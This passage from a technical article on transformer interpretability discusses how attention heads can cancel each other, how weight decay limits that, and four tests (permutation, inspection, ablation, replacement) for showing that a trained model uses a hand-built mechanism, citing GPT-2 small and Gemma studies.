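Two sets of heads with the same matrices $K_{ij}$ compute the same function, but removing a head from each can have opposite effects. Suppose two heads share one attention map, and their value-output matrices must sum to $M$. Each head can have $\tfrac12M$, or the first can have $3M$ and the second $-2M$. If each has $\tfrac12M$, removing either one halves the layer's output. If they have $3M$ and $-2M$, removing the second head triples the output, so that head looks like a suppressor.

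Two heads with different maps can also change without affecting the prediction. If the pair produces $aP-bQ$, adding the same table $cR$ to both $aP$ and $bQ$ leaves the difference unchanged. The hidden Markov theory therefore determines the difference between the two heads but not how much each attends to a given offset.

Training doesn't use all this freedom. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, discourages needless cancellation. The smallest penalty for a value-output matrix $sM$ is proportional to $|s|$, so splitting $M$ into $3M$ and $-2M$ incurs five times the penalty of an even split. If opposing heads remain after training with such a penalty, they probably have different attention maps and do something that one head couldn't.

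Head 10.7 has its own map and acts after the prediction it lowers, so its role is easier to identify. But calling it "cancelling" and the copying heads "useful" is still partly a choice of description, because head 10.7 improves the model's predictions on average, and a network whose earlier heads copied less readily would need less suppression.

### From a construction to a mechanism

Suppose a theorem proves that weights with a certain mechanism compute a function, and a trained model computes the same function. It doesn't follow that the model uses the mechanism, because many other weights may compute the function too. The inference needs four more premises, each with its own test:

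| Premise | Test | Example from a trained model | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads choose positions in the way the construction specifies | Permute the tokens | Early layers of Gemma-2-2B are mostly positional | A head's behaviour can change with the question |
| They write what the construction specifies | Inspect the value-output matrices | Head 10.7 pushes down the token it reads | A late layer receives more than token embeddings |
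| The model's output depends on them | Remove the heads | Deleting 20 random heads multiplies GPT-2 small's perplexity by 3.5 | Other heads compensate |
| Nothing else these heads do matters | Replace them by the built version | Six heads in GPT-2 small cost 0.3% | An average hides rare cases |

Later heads can compensate substantially when earlier ones are removed. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy "John", the two opposing heads had less to suppress and so wrote less against the name, which accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name. A removal test alone would therefore underestimate the copying heads' contribution.

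The replacement test is strongest when someone writes down the map before looking at the head. Thornton's maps came from the heads' own averages, so their success supports the general claim that a fixed map is enough but doesn't confirm a particular construction, such as one that puts all the weight on the previous token. None of these studies applied all four tests to the same head.

Constructions are still useful as hypotheses because they make testable predictions about details that a description of behaviour leaves out. The rotary construction predicts which frequencies a positional head should use, and Gemma's heads use them. The hidden Markov theory predicts when one head will not be enough and what sign the second must have.

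A hand-built construction can lead researchers to focus on the few heads that fit it. In the GPT-2 models, only 1% to 7% of heads met Thornton's criterion for positional heads. A construction also gives each head one function, while the apostrophe head combines two kinds of selection. Functions can also move between heads. As Voita and colleagues removed more heads from their translation model, some of the remaining positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.
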